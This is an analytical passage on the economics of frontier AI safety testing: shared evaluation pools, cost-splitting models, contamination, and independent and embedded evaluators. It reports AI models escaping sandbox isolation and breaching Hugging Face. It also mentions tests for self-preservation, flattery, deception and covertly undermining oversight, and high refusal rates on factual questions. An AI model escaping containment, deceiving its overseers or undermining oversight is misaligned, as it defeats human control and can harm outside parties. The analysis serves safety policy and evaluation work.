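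*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) traces these conditions back to the first version of the policy, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended this to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he pushed for the rewrite. He notes that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, but accepts that the company had let people believe it had bound itself to pause.

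Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to view it more favourably because Anthropic had kept its existing protections, had promised more public reporting, and, in their view, was being honest about a promise it would probably not have kept. Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. In its April 2026 update, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By July, it had added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, even in situations that the appendix does not cover.

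These policies show that both labs expected their rivals' conduct to affect how much caution made sense for them, but not that either lab has tested less as a result. OpenAI's clause allows it to relax safeguards, not tests, and is not evidence that it has done so. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. A company that wants to escape an expensive promise can also use competition as an excuse, so its own account of its motives deserves some caution.

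The cost of acting on a test result may influence how a lab interprets it. Williams and Freund report that this was another of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could oblige the company to build very costly protections or even pause, so it had an incentive not to make that declaration. A lab with that incentive could read an ambiguous score as reassuring while still running every planned test on schedule, so outsiders would see no cut in testing.

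### Whether competition has shortened tests

Reports of shorter testing periods are more direct evidence. OpenAI cut its testers' time from months to days while trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The article, which draws on the Financial Times report, quotes a tester who thought the change was reckless and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

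There is fairly good evidence that testers have less time, since later accounts from outside testers agree. The evidence that competition is the cause is weaker, because it rests largely on the views of people involved and on the fact that competition was increasing at the same time. OpenAI's own explanation was automation. Both could have contributed, since a lab under pressure to release has more reason to automate.

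If labs shortened testing just before competitors' launches and lengthened it again afterwards, automation alone would probably not explain the shorter testing periods. Labs would have to publish their testing schedules for outsiders to check whether this happens.

### The "race to the top"

Competition could also encourage labs to test more. Anthropic has popularised the idea of a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can lead the market while taking safety seriously, and its success pushes others to follow. In the two-lab example, testing would then bring a lab more than 40 because it attracts customers. If testing brought more than 70, a lab would gain by testing even if its rival skipped it.

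There are sound economic reasons to expect the market to reward safety to some extent. Askell and colleagues explain that customers who know how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or avoid it. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years also has a reputation to protect. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that there may be a profit motive for safety, but thinks that fierce competition can distort how companies calculate it.

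Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues more optimistically that the pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for faults that make the product less useful. A company that wants an AI agent to handle its accounts will not buy one that ignores instructions, so a lab can make money by fixing that fault.

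Adler (2025), in *Don't rely on a race to the top*, agrees that this pressure exists. He describes a time when OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that users found untrustworthy. One chief executive announced on a Sunday that fixes were coming, some that day. Adler expected that once either company found a fix, the other would quickly need one too.

Adler objects that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer becomes safe enough. Anthropic often cites its safety framework as an example that others followed, but Meta published its own 17 months later. With the most dangerous models, a single developer lagging by 17 months could cause serious harm. He therefore wants minimum safety practices for all developers alongside the race to the top. He adds that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed that the race alone would be sufficient.

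The spread of safety frameworks partly supports both sides. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted one after Anthropic did in 2023, and these frameworks later became a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. One company's example can evidently raise standards elsewhere. Williams and Freund worry that it can also lower them if other companies use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

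Customer pressure probably works best on problems that customers experience themselves. Users soon notice if a model flatters them or breaks their code, but they can't tell whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen, and their own subscription is no worse if it would. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for harms of this kind, so labs are likely to recover the cost of these evaluations through customer trust less reliably than the cost of testing everyday behaviour.

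An incident can quickly change how much labs value testing, because it makes a hidden danger visible and expensive. OpenAI began rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs. Some of the harm fell on Hugging Face, but OpenAI also ended up with a large bill. If labs come to expect such bills, they will value thorough testing more.

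### What the 2026 pauses cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for safety reasons in August and September 2026. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

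OpenAI stopped work again in September, after a model in training used a misconfigured network service on the 20th to get around its isolation and gain limited access to the internet. The company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, by the Chinese technology site IT之家. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI confirmed that it had also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

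Neither company has published an estimate of what the pauses cost. But according to IT之家's summary of OpenAI's November account, the company accepts that requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training slows its releases, and expects this to let it proceed with more confidence. OpenAI had claimed in an earlier policy post that safety "does not stand in the way of progress". Both statements can be true if slowing a release prevents a much longer interruption later.

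The length of a pause is a poor measure of how much money it costs a lab. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, close to the 30-day delay in the invented example. But a lab that stops training can keep selling its existing models. It loses money only later, if the pause delays its next model, and it may make up some of the time by rearranging other work.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the delay cost in the example, because customers could not buy a model that OpenAI had planned to sell. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it lost only the extra profit the newer model would have earned. Outsiders do not know how large that profit was or how many customers went to a rival.

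The pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which competition always forces labs to press ahead, because two leading labs accepted delays that no law required. But OpenAI was responding to incidents in which its own models had escaped their restrictions, and another could have seriously harmed the company. The two labs also paused within weeks of each other, so each may have lost less ground by waiting. A harder test would be whether a lab would delay a profitable model because it endangered outsiders, even if the lab had had no incident of its own and its closest rival went ahead.

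## How sharing the cost changes a lab's decision

Under pooling, several labs pay jointly for an evaluation suite that all of them use, instead of each building its own. Let F be the cost of building the suite and v the cost of running it on one model. A lab working alone pays F + v to test its first model. If n labs split the building cost equally, each pays

F/n + v

Each lab still has to run the tests on its own model, so v stays the same. The delay cost does not appear in the formula because sharing costs does not bring a release forward.

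In the invented two-lab example, the tests cost each lab $10 million. Suppose $8 million of that goes to building the tests and $2 million to running them. If two labs split the building cost, each pays $6 million in total. With five labs, each pays $3.6 million, and with ten, $2.8 million. Most of the saving comes from the first few partners, and no pool can bring a lab's cost below $2 million, because each lab still pays to run the tests.

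The formula assumes that a shared suite costs no more to build than a private one. In practice, it would cost more, because the labs would have to agree on what to test and adapt the software to each lab's models. But a pool of five would still save money as long as its suite cost less than 40, five times the cost of a private one.

### What the money saved can do

Suppose the two labs in the example join a pool with three others. If both test, each gains 40 − 3.6 − 9 = 27.4, up from 21. A lab that tests while its rival skips testing gets 40 − 3.6 − 60 = −23.6, which is better than −30 but still a heavy loss.

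A lab that skips testing while its rival tests still gains G under pooling. Pooling therefore removes the prisoner's dilemma only if G is between 21 and 27.4. Below 21 there was no dilemma, and above 27.4 a lab still does better by skipping. Within that range, pooling only turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which a lab does better by testing only if its rival also tests.

Pooling also helps labs that were already in an assurance game. A lab now tests if it thinks the chance that its rival will test is above 23.6/(51 − G), instead of 30/(51 − G). When G is 11, this threshold falls from 75% to 59%. In the earlier case of four rivals, the 66% chance that all of them test is now high enough for the lab to test too.

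More funding wouldn't help much. Even if a donor paid for all of the tests, a lab that tested alone would lose 20, because its rival would still have 30 days to win over the lab's customers.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that the race is the main obstacle, using a model that leaves out the cost of tests. Three labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them would destroy the business of all three. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of catastrophe, by at least 0.083. Of this, 0.075 comes from the contest for commercial leadership, 0.005 from each lab bearing only part of the risk it creates, and 0.0025 from the lower value of later profits. Cheaper tests would change none of these amounts. But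 Gan set the strength of the contest to make the labs race at an assumed speed, which partly explains the contest's large share.

In Gan's model, labs do slow down if they share their discoveries about capabilities, which are much more valuable than tests. If every lab published these discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Labs are far less likely to agree to this than to sharing tests, and the discoveries would also reach rivals abroad.

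### What the time saved can do

Ready-made tests might also shorten the delay. A lab in a pool could start testing as soon as its model is finished, whereas a lab that only then starts writing questions and collecting experts' scores has to complete that work first.

Suppose this cuts the delay from 30 days to 15 and halves its cost. If both labs test, each gains 40 − 3.6 − 4.5 = 31.9. A lab that tests alone gains 40 − 3.6 − 30 = 6.4, so it now benefits from testing even if it knows its rival will skip.

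If the rival tests, the lab compares 31.9 with G. But G probably shrinks too, since skipping now gives a lab only 15 days to win its rival's customers. If G falls from 40 to 20, each lab does better by testing, whether or not the other tests. If G stayed at 40, one lab might test while the other skipped testing to win its customers.

The table separates the effects of money and time. The last column shows the result for the lab that tests.

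| Arrangement | Cost of tests | Delay | Both labs test | One tests, its rival skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab builds its own tests | 10 | 30 days | 21 | −30 |
| Five labs share the tests | 3.6 | 30 days | 27.4 | −23.6 |
| Each builds its own, with half the delay | 10 | 15 days | 25.5 | 0 |
| Five share, with half the delay | 3.6 | 15 days | 31.9 | 6.4 |

Sharing the testing bill saves a lab 6.4 whether or not its rival tests. Halving the delay saves it 4.5 if the rival also tests and 30 if the rival does not. Sharing the bill is therefore worth slightly more when both labs test. Halving the delay still matters more to the decision in this example, because it removes most of the risk of testing alone and reduces the reward for skipping tests.

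This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that releasing 30 days after a rival costs 60, six times as much as the tests. If releasing that late cost less than 12.8, halving the delay would save a lab that tests alone less than pooling does.

Halving the delay may also be too optimistic. Ready-made tests save little time for a lab that already builds its own during training, and they don't make it faster to run a laboratory trial or fix a fault. A pool would probably save the most time on work that labs now tend to skip, such as the task-specific fine-tuning that Adler wants all the leading companies to do. The pool could prepare the training data once, and each lab could use it as soon as it had a model to test.

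Labs might also use some of the benefit to go faster. In one of Gan's scenarios, safety research becomes 25% more productive, which would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed. But the labs speed up, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tries, speeding up cancels 26–34% of the benefit. The 75% starting risk is an assumption at the upper end of Gan's range, but labs could plausibly respond this way if shared tests made them feel safer.

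In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper computing improves safety only under some conditions, which depend on whether safety or performance gains more from additional computing power. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals can often make things worse. Shared safety tests are a safer subsidy than cheap computing because a lab can't easily use them to build a stronger product, though it could spend the money it saves on anything.

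### Why no lab builds the best test

A pool could also pay for tests that no lab would build alone, such as a larger version of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. Suppose such a test costs 8 to build and is worth 3 to each of five labs, after running costs. None of them would build it alone, but it is worth 15 to the five together, so they would gain 7 by building it jointly. In general, a group of labs gains from building a test if its combined value to them exceeds the building cost, F.

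Felstead says joint testing can also catch dangers that a single lab would overlook. This is likely when labs combine their different tests, but if they replace their own tests with one common suite, they all miss the dangers it doesn't cover.

A test's combined value to the labs leaves out most of what the public gains from it. If the same test were worth only 1 to each lab, a pool would not build it, even if it might save many lives. This is one reason to use public money. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund frontier evaluation as a public good, as they fund measurement standards, and keep it independent of the companies whose systems it assesses.

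In economics, a good is public if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and keeping people from using it is prohibitively expensive. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) traces this definition to economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 work and adds that both properties are matters of degree. A good that has the first property but not the second, such as a toll road, is a club good.

A private evaluation suite is closest to a club good, because five labs can use it as easily as one and its owners can keep a sixth lab out. It isn't a pure club good, since each new user adds to the risk of contamination. Publishing the suite would make it a public good but might destroy much of its value.

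A lab that can use a test without paying for it has a reason not to pay, a problem economists call free-riding. If five labs split the cost of 8 equally, each pays 1.6 for a test worth 3 to it and gains 1.4. A lab that got the test for nothing would gain the full 3, and the other four would still come out ahead paying 2 each. Three labs could also cover the cost, at about 2.67 each, but two would have to pay 4 each, more than the test is worth to them. A lab that expects three others to pay therefore has a reason not to, but if three labs don't pay, nobody builds the test.

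*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that safety research also has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to other companies. Alongside public grants, it suggests requiring AI companies to buy insurance. If they bought it from a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, their premiums could pay for joint safety research, and no company could refuse to contribute.

### How to divide the bill

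Equal shares are simple, but they burden a small lab more than a large one. Splitting the bill in proportion to revenue fixes this but may drive the largest lab away. The table shows three ways to split a building cost of 8 among five labs of very different sizes.

| Lab's share of the five labs' revenue | Equal shares | By revenue | By revenue, with no lab paying more than a third |
|---|---|---|---|
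| 50% | 1.6 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 7% | 1.6 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 3% | 1.6 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Suppose the test is still worth 3 to each lab. If the labs divide the bill by revenue, the largest has to pay 4, so it leaves. The second-largest then has half of the remaining revenue and would also have to pay 4, so it leaves too. The others follow in turn for the same reason until the pool collapses. Capping each lab's share at one third of the bill prevents this, because every lab then pays less than 3. The danger is smaller if large labs value testing more than small ones do, which seems likely, since large labs have more business to lose after an accident.

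Labs could also divide the bill by training compute, the computing power each lab uses to train its models. This is arguably fair, because the labs that train the largest models probably create most of the need for difficult tests. But labs guard their compute figures closely, and an outsider would find them harder to check than revenue. A pool that used either measure would probably need an independent accountant to collect the figures, so that members did not see one another's.

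The pool could instead charge a fee for each model tested. If five labs each tested four models a year, a fee of 0.4 per model would recover the 8. The labs that test most would pay most, but each lab would also have a small reason to test less, because skipping a test saves the fee. Under annual dues, a lab has already paid its share, and each extra test costs it only v. It would probably be best to cover the building cost with dues and the running cost with fees. The dues would have to continue, because new models soon need new tests.

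### Who can use the tests

A pool that publishes its tests helps every lab, including those that could not afford to join, but its members then have little reason to keep paying. Restricting the tests to members gives labs a reason to join and pay. However, the labs that stay outside are likely to include those that care least about testing, and their models may pose the greatest risk to the public.

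In the two-lab example, a rival that skips testing hurts a member far more than one that doesn't pay its share. Each of the first five labs saves about 0.27 if a sixth joins the pool and pays. But a member that tests gets 27.4 if its close rival also tests and −23.6 if the rival skips, a difference of 51. The member would therefore be better off giving its rival the tests for free, as long as the rival uses them.

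Free access would not always be enough to persuade the rival. The rival would pay only the 2 it costs to run the suite, so it would gain 29 if both labs tested, but it would still skip testing if G were above 29. Paying members would also want the same deal. One compromise is to charge outsiders only the running cost, while members decide what the pool builds next and get new tests first. To limit leaks, the pool could publish its methods and danger thresholds but keep the test questions secret, and have its own staff run the tests on any lab's model.

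### How US electricity companies share costs

US nuclear utilities have paid for a joint safety body since 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island to set standards, inspect their plants and spread lessons from failures. INPO's operating budget is about $110 million, funded mostly by members' dues, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Its board approves the dues each year, and each member's share depends on how many plant sites and reactor units it has.

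INPO has used this rule since at least 2007, when its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* described it and the budget was $81.6 million. Anyone can count reactors, so members have little to argue about and don't have to reveal commercial secrets. A pool of AI labs could count models instead, but a lab could keep its count down by calling a new model an update.

Members also contribute people. Staff on loan, mostly from utilities, make up about a third of INPO's technical workforce and usually stay for 18 to 24 months. For 2025, INPO expected about 650 more people to help with short assignments, such as inspecting another company's plant. AI labs could lend specialists to a pool, and this might be worth more than cash when few people have the necessary skills.

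INPO's members have strong reasons to stay. An accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them, and INPO could suspend a member that refused to fix a serious problem. As of 2007 it had never needed to suspend anyone, but it warned that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance. The utilities' collective insurer also reads INPO's inspection reports. A pool that only supplied tests could not put this pressure on its members, so a lab could pay its dues, skip the tests and release its model.

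The utilities also save money through INPO. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says in Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. According to INPO's 2007 report, the typical plant had six automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, but most plants had none by 2007. INPO was describing its own success, and government regulation surely helped, but fewer shutdowns clearly benefit the company that runs the plant. An AI lab that finds its model can help make a pathogen gets no comparable saving and may have to spend more on safeguards.

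Newer nuclear companies have been slower to join INPO. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. Scott Morris, a consultant and former official at the regulator, said newcomers had not seen the benefits and were more likely to regard INPO as red tape. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). A voluntary pool of AI labs could also attract established companies but struggle to recruit new ones.

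The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is closer to a pool that builds tests, because it does research for its members instead of inspecting them. Its members account for about 90% of US electric utility revenue, according to EnergyTech's *Electric Power Research Institute*. The National Academies report that utilities at first paid dues under a fixed formula based on their customers, generation and revenue.

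Members now also choose much of what they fund. EPRI's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show 2024 revenue of $491.7 million, including $238.5 million from memberships and $250.2 million from separately funded projects and contracts, some of it government work. In its 2025 price list for one Kentucky cooperative, EPRI offered membership of a gas turbine research programme for $36,810, down from a posted price of $43,306. The cooperative was in the last year of a three-year commitment, with a minimum payment of $250,000 for non-nuclear research.

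A menu of this kind would let an AI lab pay for cyber tests without also paying for biology tests it did not want. But the tests that matter most to the public may be ones few labs would choose. EPRI avoids part of this problem by having every member fund a core programme on emerging technology. A pool of labs could likewise have every member fund dangerous-capability evaluations and let each lab choose which other tests to fund.

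EPRI also mixes open and restricted access. Under EPRI's *Distribution Area Quick Reference*, companies that fund a project get its results at no extra cost for the years they pay. EPRI sells some reports and makes many results from the core programme free to the public. This mix works better for research reports than it would for test questions, since a report on gas turbines is just as useful after a competitor has read it.

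Companies can share costs even when they compete. INPO reported in 2007 that utilities had kept cooperating after deregulation made some of them competitors. But neither INPO nor EPRI asks members to keep a finished product off the market while rivals sell theirs, as a careful AI lab would still have to do after joining a pool.

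## Which tests and testers labs already share

AI labs already share some tests and testers. They run the same free software, ask their models the same expert-written questions, and let the same outside organisations examine those models. Two labs have also tested each other's models. Labs rarely split the cost, and usually a government, a charity or a single lab pays to build what they share.

### Free testing software

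The UK's AI Security Institute released a free program called Inspect in May 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should work on them, and a scoring method. Inspect sends the tasks to the model, runs any code the model writes in an isolated environment, and records each step. Because these parts are separate, a tester can run the same test on another lab's model without rewriting it.

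The British government pays for most of the software's development, and each lab pays for its own test runs. The software saves labs some of the engineering work of building tests, such as the person-week that Kapoor and colleagues once needed to set up a benchmark, but labs still have to find experts to write the tasks. The main weakness is that a fault in the software can distort every user's results, although more people can notice the fault when the code is public.

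Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for alignment testing, in October 2025. A tester describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an AI agent discovering fraud at the company it works for. One AI model plays the people and tools in that situation and tries to provoke bad behaviour from the model under test. Another model then reads the conversation and scores it for problems such as deception. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models from several companies, using 111 of these descriptions.

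Petri saves labs much of the work of writing test conversations and reading the results. But labs that rely on the same AI judge will miss the same things, and the model under test may detect that the situation is artificial. Because the tool is public, a lab could also train its model to do well on it, deliberately or not, without improving how the model behaves elsewhere.

Anthropic would have needed to build this tool anyway, and it may also benefit from letting rivals use it for free. In the two-lab example, a careful lab gains if free tests persuade its rival to test.

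### Expert-written questions

OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's recent models have all been tested on the Virology Capabilities Test. Outside organisations built the test, so the labs did not each have to recruit their own virologists. A shared test also lets labs compare rival models, though the comparison is only fair if the labs try equally hard to draw out their models' abilities.

Test builders can't simply publish questions like these, because of contamination and because the questions themselves can be dangerous. A good question about why a virology experiment failed, together with its correct answer, would help anyone attempting that experiment. Several hundred such questions and answers would come close to a troubleshooting guide, and the choice of questions would show which steps experts consider hardest.

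Cyber tests built on zero-days are even harder to share. Each task contains a way into software that people are using, so anyone who obtains the test could use it to break in. The responsible course is to tell the software's maker about the flaw, but contamination becomes likely once the maker announces it. The test is therefore useful for only a limited time, and five labs would get more use out of it in that time than one.

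### How a shared test loses its value

Sharing a test increases the risk of contamination. Suppose each lab that holds the questions has a 5% chance per year of letting them into a training set. If five labs hold them, the chance that at least one lets them in during a given year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With ten labs, it is about 40%. If the questions reach a public website, they can end up in every lab's training data.

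The damage from contamination depends on the type of test. On a knowledge test, it makes a model look more knowledgeable than it is, so a lab might add safeguards that the model doesn't need. Worse, testers may get used to blaming high scores on contamination and overlook a real danger. On a safeguard test, contamination makes a model look safer than it is, because the model learns to refuse the particular requests in the test but still answers similar requests from users.

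A shared test can also stop being useful for every lab at once. The virology test is already saturated: models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Other tests become outdated as the way people use models changes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Such tests reveal little about an agent that works for hours with a web browser and a code editor.

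Labs that rely on the same test suite share its blind spots. Suppose five labs have similar models with the same dangerous ability, and any one suite has a 20% chance of missing it. If all five labs use the same suite, there is a 20% chance that they all miss the danger. If they use five suites whose blind spots are unrelated, the chance is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The blind spots of real suites would overlap much more, because labs hire similar experts and read the same research. Any lab that found the danger would also have to tell the others.

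Hidden tasks, such as those SecureBio keeps private, help testers detect contamination. If a model scores 80% on tasks that labs have seen and 60% on equally difficult hidden ones, it has probably trained on some of the answers. But when outside testers run a model on the lab's own servers, the lab can record the questions, so the testers need an agreement that the lab will not keep them.

Replacing tasks regularly limits the damage from leaks and saturation. If a pool replaced a third of its tasks each year, testers could still use the rest to compare new models with old ones. A neutral organisation could also hold the tasks and run the tests itself, which would reduce the number of copies. Labs would have to trust it with unreleased models, and it would need enough staff to test several in the same week.

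None of this removes shared blind spots, so labs also need tests of their own. In the invented example, a lab in a pool of five pays 3.6 for tests instead of 10. If it spent another 2 on private tests, it would pay 5.6 and still save 4.4.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Labs can also benefit from each other's tests without handing over the questions. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal alignment tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. Felstead cites the exercise as an example of joint safety testing. Each lab accessed the other's models over the internet, much as a customer would, but with some external safeguards relaxed.

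Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for excessive flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine human oversight. It found that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. Every model tested from either company except o3 sometimes flattered or agreed with users too readily.

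OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at following a developer's instructions when these conflicted with a user's request, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On a set of difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Which models look better on this test depends on whether a lab counts wrong answers or unanswered questions, so each lab learned something from seeing how the other scored the results.

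The exercise was cheap because the tests already existed, and each lab paid for its own work. It gave both labs a second opinion, but neither saved the cost of its own testing. It covered only released models, so it didn't delay a launch, but any danger it uncovered was in a model the public could already use. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but each lab would have to show its next product to a competitor.

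A lab testing a rival's models might also emphasise their faults, or play them down so that the rival does the same in return. Even honest testers know their own models better, and OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. The labs called the exercise a pilot, but neither appears to have published results from a second round.

### Evaluators that work with several labs

Third-party evaluators can use what they learn at one lab when they test another lab's models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, including evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR also tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, which is possible when a developer lets anyone download its models.

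METR tests models from different companies on the same suite of software tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. Labs therefore get some of the benefit of a common suite without having to pay for it or agree on its contents. According to NPR, METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, though it does use the companies' products for free. Donors cover most of the cost of building the suite, while the labs contribute access and computing power.

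Several labs may depend on the same few organisations for testing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as independent evaluators it had worked with. It had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release.

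When labs share a tester, one mistake by that tester can affect several of them. ITPro reported, in an article linked from its *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that misconfigurations at Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If each lab had used a different tester, one firm's mistake would probably have affected only one of them. A shared evaluator's test environment therefore needs outside checks too.

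A shared evaluator also has little influence over a lab that does not invite it to test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied outside testing. It gives xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall. If evaluators work mainly with labs that welcome them, they may have the least contact with the labs that most need checking.

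### How independent the evaluators are

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. A lab can refuse access, limit it or offer it too late. SecureBio, for example, had only four days with Astra. An evaluator that objects may lose the chance to test the next model.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version and the models' raw reasoning text, which ordinary users do not see. In return, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report (METR, 2026). METR disclosed this at the top of the report, so readers know to be cautious, but they can't tell whether OpenAI's approval changed the content.

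An evaluator can depend on labs even if they don't pay it. METR has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and the free computing power it receives give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also shares a research centre with some lab staff, and some people on one project had close personal relationships with lab employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

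The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published an open letter on 18 September 2026 with more than 100 signatories. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions for outsiders who work inside a lab:

- **Independence.** Labs should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and its pay should not depend on what it finds. The evaluator should have full editorial control.
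- **Different viewpoints.** A lab should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to describe their methods and access, speak directly to the lab's board and publish their findings. The lab may remove information only to protect specific interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
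- **Protection from retaliation.** An evaluator that reports bad news should have reasonable protection from lawsuits and be confident of keeping its funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators should be able to use the same systems, data and tools as the lab's senior risk assessors, and talk privately with relevant staff.

Few existing arrangements would meet all five conditions. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. But Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. The arrangement seems to come close to meeting the Forum's condition on access but to fall short on independence.

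### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Evaluators who work inside a lab can look for dangers that arise before a model is finished, as the Hugging Face incident did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks also depend on the lab's procedures, such as whether it monitors all of its internal use and how it responds to warnings. An outsider who can only send questions to a model has little way of checking those procedures.

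Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit spent only six days in total at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. With so little time, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. The table lists what each will examine and the main public terms.

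| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results; a further assessment of monitoring | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
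| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has described its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, while OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. It can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the published report. But Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

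Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits on its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Apollo's statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

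The programme meets some of the Forum's conditions. OpenAI chose several organisations with different expertise, and Transluce can take its concerns to the board committee. But access falls well short of what the Forum asked for. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement could easily deter employees from reporting problems that managers would rather not discuss.

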